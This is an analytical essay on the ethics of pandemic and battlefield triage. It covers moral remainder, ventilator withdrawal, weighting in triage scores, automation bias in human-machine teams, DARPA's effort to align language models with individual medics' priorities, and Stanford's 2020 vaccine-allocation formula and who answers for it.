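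Governments cannot make that change overnight in a pandemic. Bobbitt suggests that they might instead rotate between protocols, so that they don't always sacrifice the same value. This might balance the values fairly, but it is hard to defend to a patient who dies because she fell ill in a week when the protocol put others ahead of her.

Societies also disguise these choices. Bobbitt reports that hospitals in Paterson, New Jersey, and in Queens, New York, withdrew their triage protocols after the public learned of them. *Not Thinking About the Worst*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the best reason for not publishing such plans, which is that officially ranking one group below another would set a precedent that might outlast the emergency. But without a plan, hospital staff have to make the choice with no mandate. In parts of Italy in early 2020, more than ten people were competing for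 each intensive-care bed before anyone had drafted a protocol. Doctors there were very uncomfortable when asked how they were deciding, according to *Systemising triage*.

A published formula at least ends that kind of silence, and researchers can test it, as they did New York's. But it can make a moral choice look like a medical finding. Satomi and colleagues use a frailty scale for their first sorting of patients, which they describe as based on survival. Patients who depend completely on others for basic daily activities are placed at the frailest level and get palliative care on an ordinary ward. A young man who has needed full-time help since a spinal injury could fit that description even if his chance of surviving is good.

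Their guide also tells staff to warn patients in the middle group that they will have to leave intensive care "due to therapeutic failure" if they do not improve. Some of those patients might have stayed longer in normal times, so their families would hear a medical reason for what was partly a rationing decision.

A triage formula makes the moral choices behind it public only if an outsider can see which value each number reflects and who chose it. A points score can meet this condition. Meeting it is harder with a trained model, because the developer's main moral choice may be which outcome the model predicts. A model trained on deaths in hospital gives priority to different patients from one trained on five-year survival, though the screen may show the same "priority" label for both.

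### What a justified choice still leaves owed

Even when a triage officer correctly applies the best possible rule, a patient who would have lived with a ventilator can still die. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two moral claims conflict, acting on the stronger one does not make the other disappear. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. For example, someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend to help at an accident has done the right thing, but he still owes the friend a call.

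In a later essay, *Moral Luck*, Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell him not to blame himself, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A triage officer has less to regret than the driver because illness causes the death, but more because she chose which patient would go without treatment. On Williams's view, she can be sure she chose correctly and still owe the family something, such as an honest account of the decision.

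Others hold that a justified choice leaves nothing to answer for. If a patient's claim was weaker than someone else's, the hospital did not wrong him by refusing it. Parfit comes close to this view in a footnote, where he says that a person whose claim is outweighed by others' is simply unfortunate. He grants that this is unfair in a way, but compares it to natural bad luck, which is nobody's doing. The view has a humane side, because it implies that exhausted doctors have no reason to feel guilty.

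The two sides disagree about whether an outweighed claim still has any force. On the second view, the man at the accident should call his friend out of ordinary courtesy, not because he broke a promise. This disagreement has limited practical effect in triage, because even if the decision was right, the family cannot know that until someone explains it. Taurek, who thought a private owner of the drug owed the five strangers very little, accepted that the Coast Guard captain owes a justification to the people he leaves behind, because they have an equal claim on the ship. Patients have a similar claim on a public hospital.

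Williams's view adds a reason to apologise, to provide good palliative care and to try to prevent the next shortage. It may also be a mistake to look for the moral remainder only in the triage decision. The officer may be fully justified in her choice of who gets a ventilator, while the officials who decided how many to buy are not justified in theirs. The conclusion that "nothing could have been done" would then be true only of the officer.

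### Taking a ventilator away

Withdrawal triage is the hardest case for all these views. The New Atlantis gives the hypothetical example of Mr Jones, who was put on a hospital's last ventilator yesterday and whose chances are uncertain. Today Mrs Smith needs it. She is 20 years younger, doesn't have his diabetes or high blood pressure, and is more likely to recover. She will die unless the doctors take the ventilator from Jones, who will die without it.

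Some hold that withdrawing a ventilator is morally equivalent to withholding it. Had the two patients arrived together, a hospital trying to save the most lives would have chosen Smith, and a one-day difference in arrival seems too small to change that choice. Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served as a principle, so in their view Jones gains no priority by having arrived first. A ban on withdrawal could also make doctors reluctant to try a ventilator on a patient who might not benefit, since they could not reassign it for weeks.

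Others think a patient already in treatment has a stronger claim. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* objects that taking treatment from someone who still needs it, without his consent, violates the equality of lives and the priority of the sickest. It adds that the practice is unlawful in various European countries (the German parliament prohibited it in 2022) and that there is no international consensus on it. The appeal to the priority of the sickest is weak here, because it would equally forbid refusing Jones treatment when he first arrived.

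A better argument starts from ordinary medical ethics. Doctors usually regard withholding and withdrawing a treatment as equivalent when it no longer helps the patient or he no longer wants it, because stopping is then for his own sake. Jones still needs the ventilator and presumably wants to keep it, so this reason does not apply to him. Extending Taurek's island example makes the same point. Many people who would have sent the captain north at the start would hesitate to let him put the southerners back ashore once they were on board.

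Planners can weaken Jones's claim by making the terms clear at the start. New York gives each patient a trial period, and Satomi and colleagues propose at least seven days on a ventilator before two professionals not involved in the patient's care consider stopping it. If Jones knew the terms, the hospital has not broken a promise to him, but he was hardly free to refuse them if he would die without a ventilator.

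This makes withdrawal after a fixed trial easier to defend than withdrawal whenever a better candidate arrives, but the defense still depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the simulation of New York's protocol, withdrawals moved ventilators to patients who were, if anything, less likely to survive. Such a rule may reduce the number of lives saved, so people who accept withdrawal only as a way to save more lives would have no reason to accept the rule.

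### Who sets the weights

Someone who designs a score has to turn these disagreements into numbers. Suppose a committee wants to count both lives and years. An older patient has an 80% chance of surviving and would then live about ten years. A younger one has a 50% chance and would live about 50. The older patient offers more expected lives, 0.8 against 0.5, and the younger offers more expected years, 25 against 8. If each expected year counts as much as *w* lives, the two are level when

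0.8 + 8*w* = 0.5 + 25*w*

which gives a *w* of about 0.018, or one life for every 57 years. If the committee thinks that 40 years are worth as much as a life, the younger patient goes first. If it thinks the figure should be 80, the older one does.

Better data could correct the 80%, the 50% and both life expectancies, but no hospital record contains *w*. A survey could show which value of *w* most people prefer, but a majority may favour a rule because they will seldom be harmed by it, as Taurek's northerners would. A model trained on past triage officers' choices would only copy the weights they used, including any they would have been ashamed to state.

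Points for age are especially easy to misread because they can reflect a medical prediction, a moral judgement, or both. Fiest and colleagues found that 12 of 23 points-based tools counted age, always to the older patient's disadvantage. Hermsen and colleagues derived their 0.26 points a year from deaths in hospital, so their figure is a prediction that new data could overturn. A committee that believes in fair innings would want to add more points for moral reasons, and nobody could use death rates to show that it had added too many. If the designer merges the two into one number, nobody can later tell how much of it came from medical prediction. If they are kept separate, the designer can show the committee which patients change places in the ranking as the moral weight changes, before the committee chooses a figure and takes responsibility for it.

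## What happens when a person under pressure decides with a machine?

A committee can spend months choosing the weights in a triage score, but the person applying them may have only a few minutes at the end of a long shift. A machine could give that person good advice or take over the decision. It could also lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone.

### Acting against one's values

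In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that 80% of healthcare professionals had acted against their values, based on a survey of 1,683 professionals by IFF Research (2024). Some felt they were "playing God", according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Escalation of Care Research* explains that the Inquiry lacked evidence on whether the need to save resources had influenced decisions about moving patients to a higher level of care.

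Everyone in the survey had made or witnessed such decisions, so the respondents do not represent health workers in general. IFF Research got replies from only 4% of the people it emailed, and more than half of the responses came through links that ambulance services and colleagues passed on. Staff with painful memories may have been keener to answer, and respondents were recalling events from three or four years earlier.

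The question was also broad, and people mentioned keeping families away from the dying and working with too few trained nurses, as well as leaving sick patients at home. Among those who said that shortages had stopped patients from moving to a higher level of care, 89% had acted against their values. That implies about two thirds of everyone else had too, so rationing probably added to the distress but was far from its only cause. Critical care nurses reported the most conflict (92%, and 58% said it happened daily), although most had watched these decisions rather than made them. The figure for critical care doctors was 73%.

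Lasting psychological harm from acting against one's values, or from watching others do so, is often called moral injury. It differs from the moral remainder, which is what the hospital may still owe the patient. IFF Research did not test anyone for moral injury, though one doctor used the term to describe what understaffing had done to colleagues.

The survey also did not test whether stress or fatigue made decisions worse, which would require comparing the choices of similar clinicians when rested and when exhausted. But the comments show how pressure changed the basis for decisions. A paramedic described leaving people at home with oxygen levels that would have been unacceptable before the pandemic. A 111 telephone adviser said that policies changed so often in a single shift that staff could not keep up. A critical care doctor in Wales thought that intensive care would not help certain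 patients, but added, "We didn't have enough space to 'give people a go'". Like some American doctors, this doctor mixed scarcity with futility.

According to IFF Research's survey, 84% of GPs and 73% of paramedics made such decisions alone, with nobody to check their thinking. Clearer guidelines were among the things staff most often said would have given them more confidence. A machine that gives a clear recommendation would therefore appeal to them.

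### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite mistake is to reject good advice without a sound reason. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, or alert fatigue when staff have seen so many warnings that they stop reading them.

A hospital cannot detect either mistake by counting how often staff override the machine. Suppose a tool chooses correctly between two patients in 90 cases out of 100, and two officers each override it in ten of those 100 cases. The first overrides exactly the ten wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes. The second picks her ten at random, so on average she corrects one error, adds nine, and ends up with 18 wrong decisions.

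People's habits also change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split a tool's overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect of a tool is the difference it makes when someone first uses it. The habituation effect is how much that difference changes with long use. Suppose staff using a tool at first save four more patients in every 100 than they would without it, but after six months they have stopped checking its advice and save only one more. The immediate effect is 4, the habituation effect is −3 and the overall effect is 1. A short trial would measure only the immediate effect.

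Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. The effect is especially relevant in disasters, when power or network failures can remove a tool on the day staff need it most. If staff have lost the habit of assessing patients themselves, they may do worse than they would have if the hospital had never bought the tool.

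Few trials can measure any of this. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. Many trials randomly turn the tool on or off for each case, as the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts did. A dispatcher's experience with alerts can then affect how she handles calls without them, which makes the alerts' effect harder to measure.

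People often propose keeping a human in the loop as a safeguard against a biased machine, as van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) note in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* describes an experiment that tested this safeguard. Participants carried out pandemic triage with advice from either a biased or an unbiased program, neither of which explained its advice. Participants had no easy way to see the bias and did not correct for it, so it carried through into the team's decisions.

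### Three ways to divide the work

A group at TNO, a Dutch research institute, built the simulation used in several of these experiments. Patients arrive quickly at an emergency unit, and the participant, playing the doctor, sends each to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients who wait get worse. The participant works alone first, then with a program in three different arrangements. In the first, the program advises and the human decides. In the second, they divide the patients between them. In the third, the program decides about everyone, using values the human gave it beforehand.

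In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had health professionals, including experienced ambulance nurses, make decisions with a program under time pressure, then interviewed them. The professionals felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the program's explanations during the task, possibly because of time pressure or too much trust in the program, but afterwards said the explanations were useful. Staff may therefore not read a tool's explanations during a surge, even if the explanations are excellent.

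Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) then ran a version with measurements, using 21 people with no medical background. Each handled 16 patients per arrangement, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged beforehand which choices followed the guidelines. A simple model of illness determined who survived.

| Arrangement | Followed the guidelines, compared with working alone | Simulated survivors, compared with working alone | Moral load |
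|---|---|---|---|
| Program advises | more often | more | no clear difference |
| Human and program divide patients | more often, and the most of all | more | no clear difference |
| Program decides alone | no clear difference | no clear difference | lower |

Participants rated their own moral load, the strain of having to make moral choices. Handing every decision to the program reduced this strain, which would be attractive after the pandemic. But the program followed guidelines less closely and had worse patient survival than the teams in which the human stayed involved. Dividing the patients between the human and the program did not reduce the strain, perhaps because the program passed the most closely balanced cases back to the human.

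The results are less certain than they look in the table. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Each arrangement also had its own set of 16 patients, and one set may have been easier. The nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left, while some participants seem to have deliberately broken a guideline to keep a bed for someone sicker. Following the guidelines is therefore only a rough measure of good triage.

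More worryingly, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though the program made every decision in one of them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, a hospital should not treat staff saying they feel in control as proof that they are.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a clearer difference among 72 people in a firefighting simulation. They trusted the program's moral judgement more, agreed with it more and had more control over the program when it had less autonomy.

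The Dutch program's arithmetic also shows how easily a person's stated values can have effects that person did not intend. A patient gets 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms. The program then adds up ratings from −1 to +1 for age, profession, fitness, gender and marital status, divides the sum by five and adds the result to the points. A total of 3 or more means intensive care, and a total from 2 up to 3 means the ward. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 arrives with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His ratings add up to −4, so his total is

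2 + (−4 ÷ 5) = 1.2

and the program sends him home. But his low fitness alone, rated −0.5, would have given him 1.9 and sent him home too. The cut-offs fall exactly on the symptom scores, so the slightest disadvantage costs a patient a whole level of care. A participant who merely ticked "married people first" is unlikely to have foreseen that.

The participants' stated values also had no visible connection to their decisions. On a scale from −1 to +1, average agreement was close to zero in every arrangement. It was −0.14 even when the program applied those same values, which suggests that the measure was faulty. Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that asking people directly about age or marriage does not make them think deeply enough, and that it would be better to put them in situations where they have to choose.

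### Building a machine that decides like the medic

The American programme In the Moment tests whether a machine's decisions about whom to treat fall within the range of decisions that experts make. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that experienced people disagree about hard decisions on the battlefield, so there is no agreed answer against which to mark a machine. DARPA borrowed the test from medical imaging, where researchers check whether a program's outline of an organ falls within the range of outlines that radiologists drew when they disagreed about its edge.

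Its researchers first give medics scenarios without a right answer and use their choices to estimate how strongly each medic holds certain priorities, called attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

- merit focus, or how far the medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far the medic favours people from their own unit
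- personal safety, or how much weight the medic gives to their own protection
- search or stay, or how readily the medic leaves a patient to look for others

The next step is to make a language model choose as that medic would. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues built software for this at Kitware, a company working on the programme, and describe it in *ALIGN* (2025). The simplest method is to give the model a written instruction. To steer it towards "moral desert", which is close to merit focus, they instruct it to favour patients who were hurt while helping others or were blameless for their injuries. To steer it the other way, they instruct it to give moral conduct little weight.

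In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the more serious injuries. Without special instructions, the model gives priority to the thief because he is worse hurt. When the same model is instructed to reward moral desert, it gives priority to the other person, although the injuries are the same, and explains that this person has more "moral merit".

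Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which the language model scores how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a separate formula then picks the option closest to the medic's own level of that attribute. In an invented example, treating the thief scores 0.1 for merit focus and treating the other person scores 0.9, so the formula would pick the other person for a medic whose own level is near 0.9.

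| Medic's merit focus | Distance to "thief first" | Distance to "other person first" | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | other person |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | thief |

This makes the machine's choice easy to trace. But injury severity counts in the final step only if one of the attributes captures it.

Ravichandran and colleagues score alignment as the share of scenarios in which the model picks the option closest to its target. Without steering, the models scored almost exactly 50%, presumably because they gave the same answer whether the target was high or low. With written instructions, four language models averaged between 66% and 75% over six attributes. Two versions of Kaleido, a model built to weigh human values, averaged 81% and 83%. Both matched the target every time for following a protocol, but only half the time for fairness.

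A model that always matched its target would score 100%, even if the target was to neglect the most severely injured. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link alignment to any clinical outcome.

### Would medics hand over the decision?

McVay and colleagues tested the method with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each person's attributes, then showed that person the decisions of several machines, some similar to them and some not. People trusted the similar machines more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

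The result for delegation looks much stronger, but it comes from a forced choice. Participants had to choose between an aligned machine and an unsteered one, and they chose the aligned machine 85% of the time. A medic who would never delegate to either machine would still count as preferring one of them, so the figure does not show how many would really delegate.

British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the government laboratory Dstl, researchers first measured the participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, set to be either like or unlike them.

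Hiding the AI stopped people's general feelings about machines from influencing their answers, and DARPA had planned a similar blind comparison from the start. But the concealment also limits the conclusions, because someone who agrees to delegate to an apparent colleague has not agreed to delegate to a machine, and might have refused if told the truth. In its March 2026 announcement, Dstl gave no results on willingness to delegate and said only that greater confidence in delegating "could" mean quicker treatment for more people.

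DARPA originally planned the programme's second phase around mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase began in April 2025, extended the work to cybersecurity and aimed at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody approves individual decisions. It also required machines to balance several attributes. The target was that people would prefer the aligned machine to the unsteered one 85% of the time, up from 60%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which is a much stronger claim than a preference between two machines.

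### Is resemblance a good reason for trust?

The programme assumes that people will rightly trust a machine that shares their priorities, but a medic may trust it simply because it agrees with her. If she tends to favour soldiers from her own unit, a machine aligned with her will favour them too, and she is unlikely to object. A colleague with different habits might have noticed the bias. Alignment can therefore make people more willing to accept a machine while making its second opinion a weaker check on their decisions.

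Checking that the machine's decisions fall within the range of expert decisions will not catch a bias that most of the experts share. The test also measures whether the person delegating trusts the machine, while patients at the back of the queue have no say in whose priorities the machine copies.

Kitware defends the programme by arguing that accuracy alone is not enough, because a system built to maximise one number, such as the chance of survival, ignores ethical trade-offs that real triage involves. DARPA's point about disagreement is also persuasive. If two good medics would choose differently and no fact can settle the matter, it seems reasonable for a medic who must hand over the decision to prefer a substitute who shares her priorities. She would probably choose a human deputy the same way. A commander can also read a written attribute and forbid it, which is an advantage over a private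 habit.

This defence works best when the patients have similar injuries and similar prospects. Dstl describes its affiliation question as one with "all injuries being comparable". The defence works badly in the thief's case, because the steering overrode a medical difference between the patients. An army could allow alignment only for close cases, or steer the machine towards an approved policy instead of one medic's preferences. The second option would give up some of the machine's resemblance to an individual, which In the Moment set out to test, but the people bound by the policy could at least debate it beforehand.

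### What real oversight requires

Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a person may exercise control without approving every decision, by instructing the machine in advance and then checking that it acts accordingly. But a person who has to approve decisions as they arise needs more than an override button. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. They may then be blamed for something they could not have changed.

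The overseer needs enough time. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group that defines meaningful control as the ability to make informed choices soon enough to affect the outcome. Reviewing the 29 refusals and withdrawals on the worst day of the New York simulation would take nearly ten hours at 20 minutes each. An officer with two hours has about four minutes per patient, which may be enough to spot a wrong name but not to question a prognosis. Planners can calculate this before an emergency and either add reviewers or admit that the machine will in effect be deciding.

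The officer also needs information that does not come only from the machine. Longo points out that the system has already filtered and ranked what an operator sees on the screen. If a tool does not account for a patient's jaundice, a screen showing only the tool's inputs will not reveal it. The officer should be able to check the chart or call the ward, and to see which values the machine measured and which it estimated. A hospital could also have her write down her own ranking of the difficult cases before she sees the machine's. This takes time, but it gives her a ranking to compare with the machine's.

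The person deciding has authority if she can depart from the machine's recommendation without first persuading her manager. Only about half of the British professionals in the IFF Research survey felt that their employer supported them in these decisions, and fewer than a quarter felt supported by regulators. If a hospital makes staff justify every override in writing but never asks them to justify agreement, tired staff will learn to agree. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

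Finally, an officer who distrusts the machine's ranking needs another way to decide. She cannot reject a ranking of 40 patients if the only alternative is to rank them all by hand before the next ambulance arrives. She might instead have a second officer to call, a simpler score on paper, or permission to draw lots among patients she cannot rank against each other. Staff would need to practise these methods with the machine switched off, often enough to stay good at them for when it fails.

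## Who must answer for the decision?

A triage officer with enough time, information and authority can answer for how she uses a machine's ranking. She usually can't explain why the machine ranks people as it does, because other people chose the rule. Stanford Medicine, which oversees two hospital organisations in California, ran into this problem in December 2020, when its formula for allocating Covid vaccine ranked doctors who worked on Covid wards below colleagues who worked from home. The case involved vaccine rather than ventilators, and Stanford changed course within days. But it is useful for examining who is responsible, because the formula was simple and a slide describing it became public.

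### Seven of the first 5,000 doses

Stanford began vaccinating its staff on Friday 18 December. It had about 1,300 residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Their Chief Resident Council said only seven were on the list for the first 5,000 doses, even though Stanford had asked residents that same week to volunteer for extra intensive-care work. One resident complained in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) that senior doctors who had been video-calling from home were getting the vaccine before residents who put breathing tubes into patients.

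The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and people with higher scores had priority for the vaccine, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The points came from age, job and state guidance. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that employees got points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. They also got points for their job and department, based on how common Covid was there, how many tests came back positive, and what share of the hospital's tests came from people in that job.

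Take a 29-year-old resident who moves between the emergency department and the Covid wards:

1. She is too old for one of the favoured age groups and too young for the other.
2. Because she rotates between units, she has no fixed location in the hospital's records. Residents told Palo Alto Online that for this reason they got zero points.
3. Her job's share of all tests says little about her own exposure, since that share also depends on how many people do the job and how often the hospital tests them.
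4. The state guidance puts all acute-care hospitals in its top tier. If Stanford awarded points by tier, she gained nothing over a colleague in the same hospital.

A 68-year-old doctor who now sees patients only by video would get points for age and probably for his usual department. Stanford declined to confirm the details, so the explanation about location comes from what residents said they had been told.

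### A ranking turned into a sum

The California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* recommended comparing health workers first by their exposure to the virus at work, and only then by age and illness. Stanford instead added the factors together, so a high score for age could make up for low exposure.

Suppose, with invented points, that the resident gets 0.8 for exposure and 0 for age, while the older doctor gets 0.3 for exposure and 1 for age. The resident goes first under the state's sequence, but the older doctor goes first if the points are added, by 1.3 to 0.8. If the missing location cuts the resident's exposure points to zero, the older doctor goes first under both methods. Stanford would therefore have had to correct both the design and the data.

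Some of the disagreement was about aims. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, report that the formula seems to have been meant to prevent deaths rather than infections, which would justify giving weight to age. But a person's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of dying if infected. A 68-year-old with almost no exposure should therefore get little priority, but a formula that adds the factors together still gives him all his age points.

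The problem also depended on the cut-off. Mary Leonard, the paediatrics chair, told her staff that most residents and fellows would have been within the first 10,000 doses. Only 5,000 were available, and the leaders had not realised that almost no residents would be in the first 5,000. Anyone who looked at the whole ranking could have missed this, but counting the residents above the cut-off would have revealed it.

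### What the leaders knew and said

The Chief Resident Council claimed that the leaders learned of the error on Tuesday 15 December and released the list two days later without changing it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether they had known. He said that the lists were drafts for review, which people had published and read as final, and that the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning. The accounts conflict on the most important point, whether the leaders knowingly released a flawed list, and the leaders' apology does not settle it. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) quotes them as writing that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", but they also wrote that they had not anticipated the outcome.

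Early explanations blamed the formula. Tim Morrison, a director of the ambulatory care team, told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", as BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports. An email to paediatric trainees used similar language. In its official statement on Friday, Stanford took "complete responsibility" for the errors.

That evening, residents queued for whatever doses were left. Stanford then dropped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. The revised method put workplace exposure first, with intensive care, emergency and Covid units at the top, other parts of the hospital next, and outpatient and remote work last. It still considered age and illness. By Monday night the hospital had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. Department heads know who is treating Covid patients, so the change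 was probably an improvement, but their nominations are harder for an outsider to check than a formula.

A hospital could also have used a much simpler written rule from the start. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its Covid units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in one priority group, and at least some of them got their appointments by lottery.

### Was there a responsibility gap?

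In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. Longo describes how this can look inside an organisation. Designers say they built only an early framework, testers say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted by itself, although it can't be held to account.

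Some of what Stanford's staff said sounds similar. An associate dean, Laurence Katznelson, told protesters that "it was no one's malicious fault", according to The Washington Post's *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020). He may well have been right about malice, but people can be at fault without meaning any harm. Although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, tags the case as machine learning, people wrote every rule in the formula, so what they had done was not hidden inside a learned model.

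A neurology resident told a reporter by email that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times, so "the ones who ultimately approved the decisions are responsible". Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical algorithms, also objected to blaming "an error in the algorithm" when people had designed it. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to staff and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training. The result would have been clear almost immediately. Stanford's leaders also had some warning, because the Association of American Medical Colleges had told large teaching hospitals to count residents who treat patients as essential workers.

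This reply is convincing about answerability, but it doesn't settle how much blame anyone deserves. If the council is right about Tuesday, some leaders knew of the fault, had time to act and went ahead, and they deserve serious blame. If Sehgal's account is complete, the failure was careless checking and a draft that went out too soon. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor, called it an honest mistake. In either case, someone could have explained to the residents why they were not on the list.

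Longo also reports a more precise version of the idea, in which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) separate four gaps:

- nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm
- nobody can explain the decision to the people it affects
- public bodies give citizens no explanation
- nobody is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm

Stanford came closest to the last of these. The residents knew they had no fixed unit, but they had no part in designing the formula. The committee could change it but apparently did not notice the problem. Karen Hao, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents were involved in the decision and that there was no way to give feedback once the list was out. This gap between the residents and the committee came from how Stanford had organised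 the decision, and including one resident on the committee might have closed it.

A trained model makes the reply harder to defend. If a model has learned to treat blank fields as a sign of low risk, nobody wrote that rule, and the developer may not know it exists. But people still chose the training data, the outcome to predict and the tests, and decided to use the model on real patients. If nobody can explain the model's rankings well enough, a hospital can refuse to use it to withhold treatment, and must answer for that choice if it uses the model anyway. A properly tested model may still fail in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame for a drug's unknown side effect, though the hospital would still owe the family an explanation.

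### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different worry, that the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Taking the blame protects the machine's reputation and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

Stanford is a poor example of this. Morrison and Katznelson had to face angry colleagues, but neither seems to have been publicly singled out for blame, and senior executives signed the apology. If anything, the blame fell on the formula instead of on people. That may happen more easily when a tool sorts a whole workforce at once and no staff member approves the individual results.

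A triage officer who works from a machine's ranking of patients for ventilators is in a much worse position. Her name is on every decision and the family knows to ask for her, while nobody at the bedside has met the developer. Longo cites Ben Green's argument (2022) that rules requiring human approval can shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff, who may be approving decisions without really reviewing them. If a hospital gives an officer four minutes per patient and no access to the chart, her approval is little more than a formality. If she then misses an error, most of the blame should go to whoever set those conditions.

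But this does not excuse everyone who works with the software. If an officer had time to read the chart, saw that the software had used another patient's blood tests and approved the ranking anyway, she is to blame. Automation bias may explain why she approved it, but it is a weaker excuse when she had seen the error.

### What each party controls

A fair division of responsibility follows what each party could have known and changed.

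| Party | What it controls | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | the examination, the data entered, the conversation with the family | whether the data were accurate, and whether anyone reported an obvious mistake |
| Triage officer | how to apply the rule, and when to override it | each decision, so far as time, information and authority allowed |
| Hospital that adopted the tool | the choice of tool, local testing, staffing, the power to stop using it | whether the tool suited its patients and staff could challenge it |
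| Developer | the design, the training data, the outcome predicted, the warnings to users | known faults, inadequate tests and misleading claims |
| Authority that wrote the rule | the aims, exclusions, weights and cut-offs | whether the rule served its stated aims, and whether anyone revised it when evidence changed |
| Government | funding, stockpiles, beds and staff before the emergency | how much shortage it chose to risk, and why |

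One organisation can have several of these roles. Stanford wrote, adopted and ran its own formula, so it could not blame an outside developer. It could not easily blame the state either, because the state guidance based priority on exposure "during work, not outside of work", whereas Leonard said the formula favoured people at greatest risk of catching the virus outside the hospital.

The authorities that wrote the wider rules were also answerable. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) argues that the federal vaccine committee's protocol contradicted its own principles of maximising benefits, promoting justice and reducing health inequities. One objection is that the protocol gave health workers overly broad priority in the first phase. Sharif Vakili, one of the Stanford residents, similarly said that a hospital administrator was at no greater risk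 than a supermarket cashier. If these criticisms are right, even a perfect ranking of Stanford's staff would have put some of them ahead of people in the community with a better claim. Stanford would answer for the order within its list, and the federal committee for putting nearly everyone on that list ahead of workers such as supermarket cashiers.

Clinicians can report errors that nobody else is in a position to see, though their part in this table may look small. If a nurse sees that the system has ranked a confused patient as alert, she has information that the developer and the government will never have. She can be held responsible for reporting it, provided the hospital has given her someone to report it to.

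### Responsibility for the shortage

In theory, at least, one can separate the harm caused by a shortage from the harm caused by the choice made during it.

Suppose 20 patients need ventilators, a hospital has ten, and everyone who goes without one dies. If all 20 patients had ventilators, 14 would survive. The best choice the triage officer could make with the information available would save nine, but the rule she follows saves seven.

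| | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Ventilators for all 20 | 14 |
| Ten ventilators, best available choice | 9 |
| Ten ventilators, actual choice | 7 |

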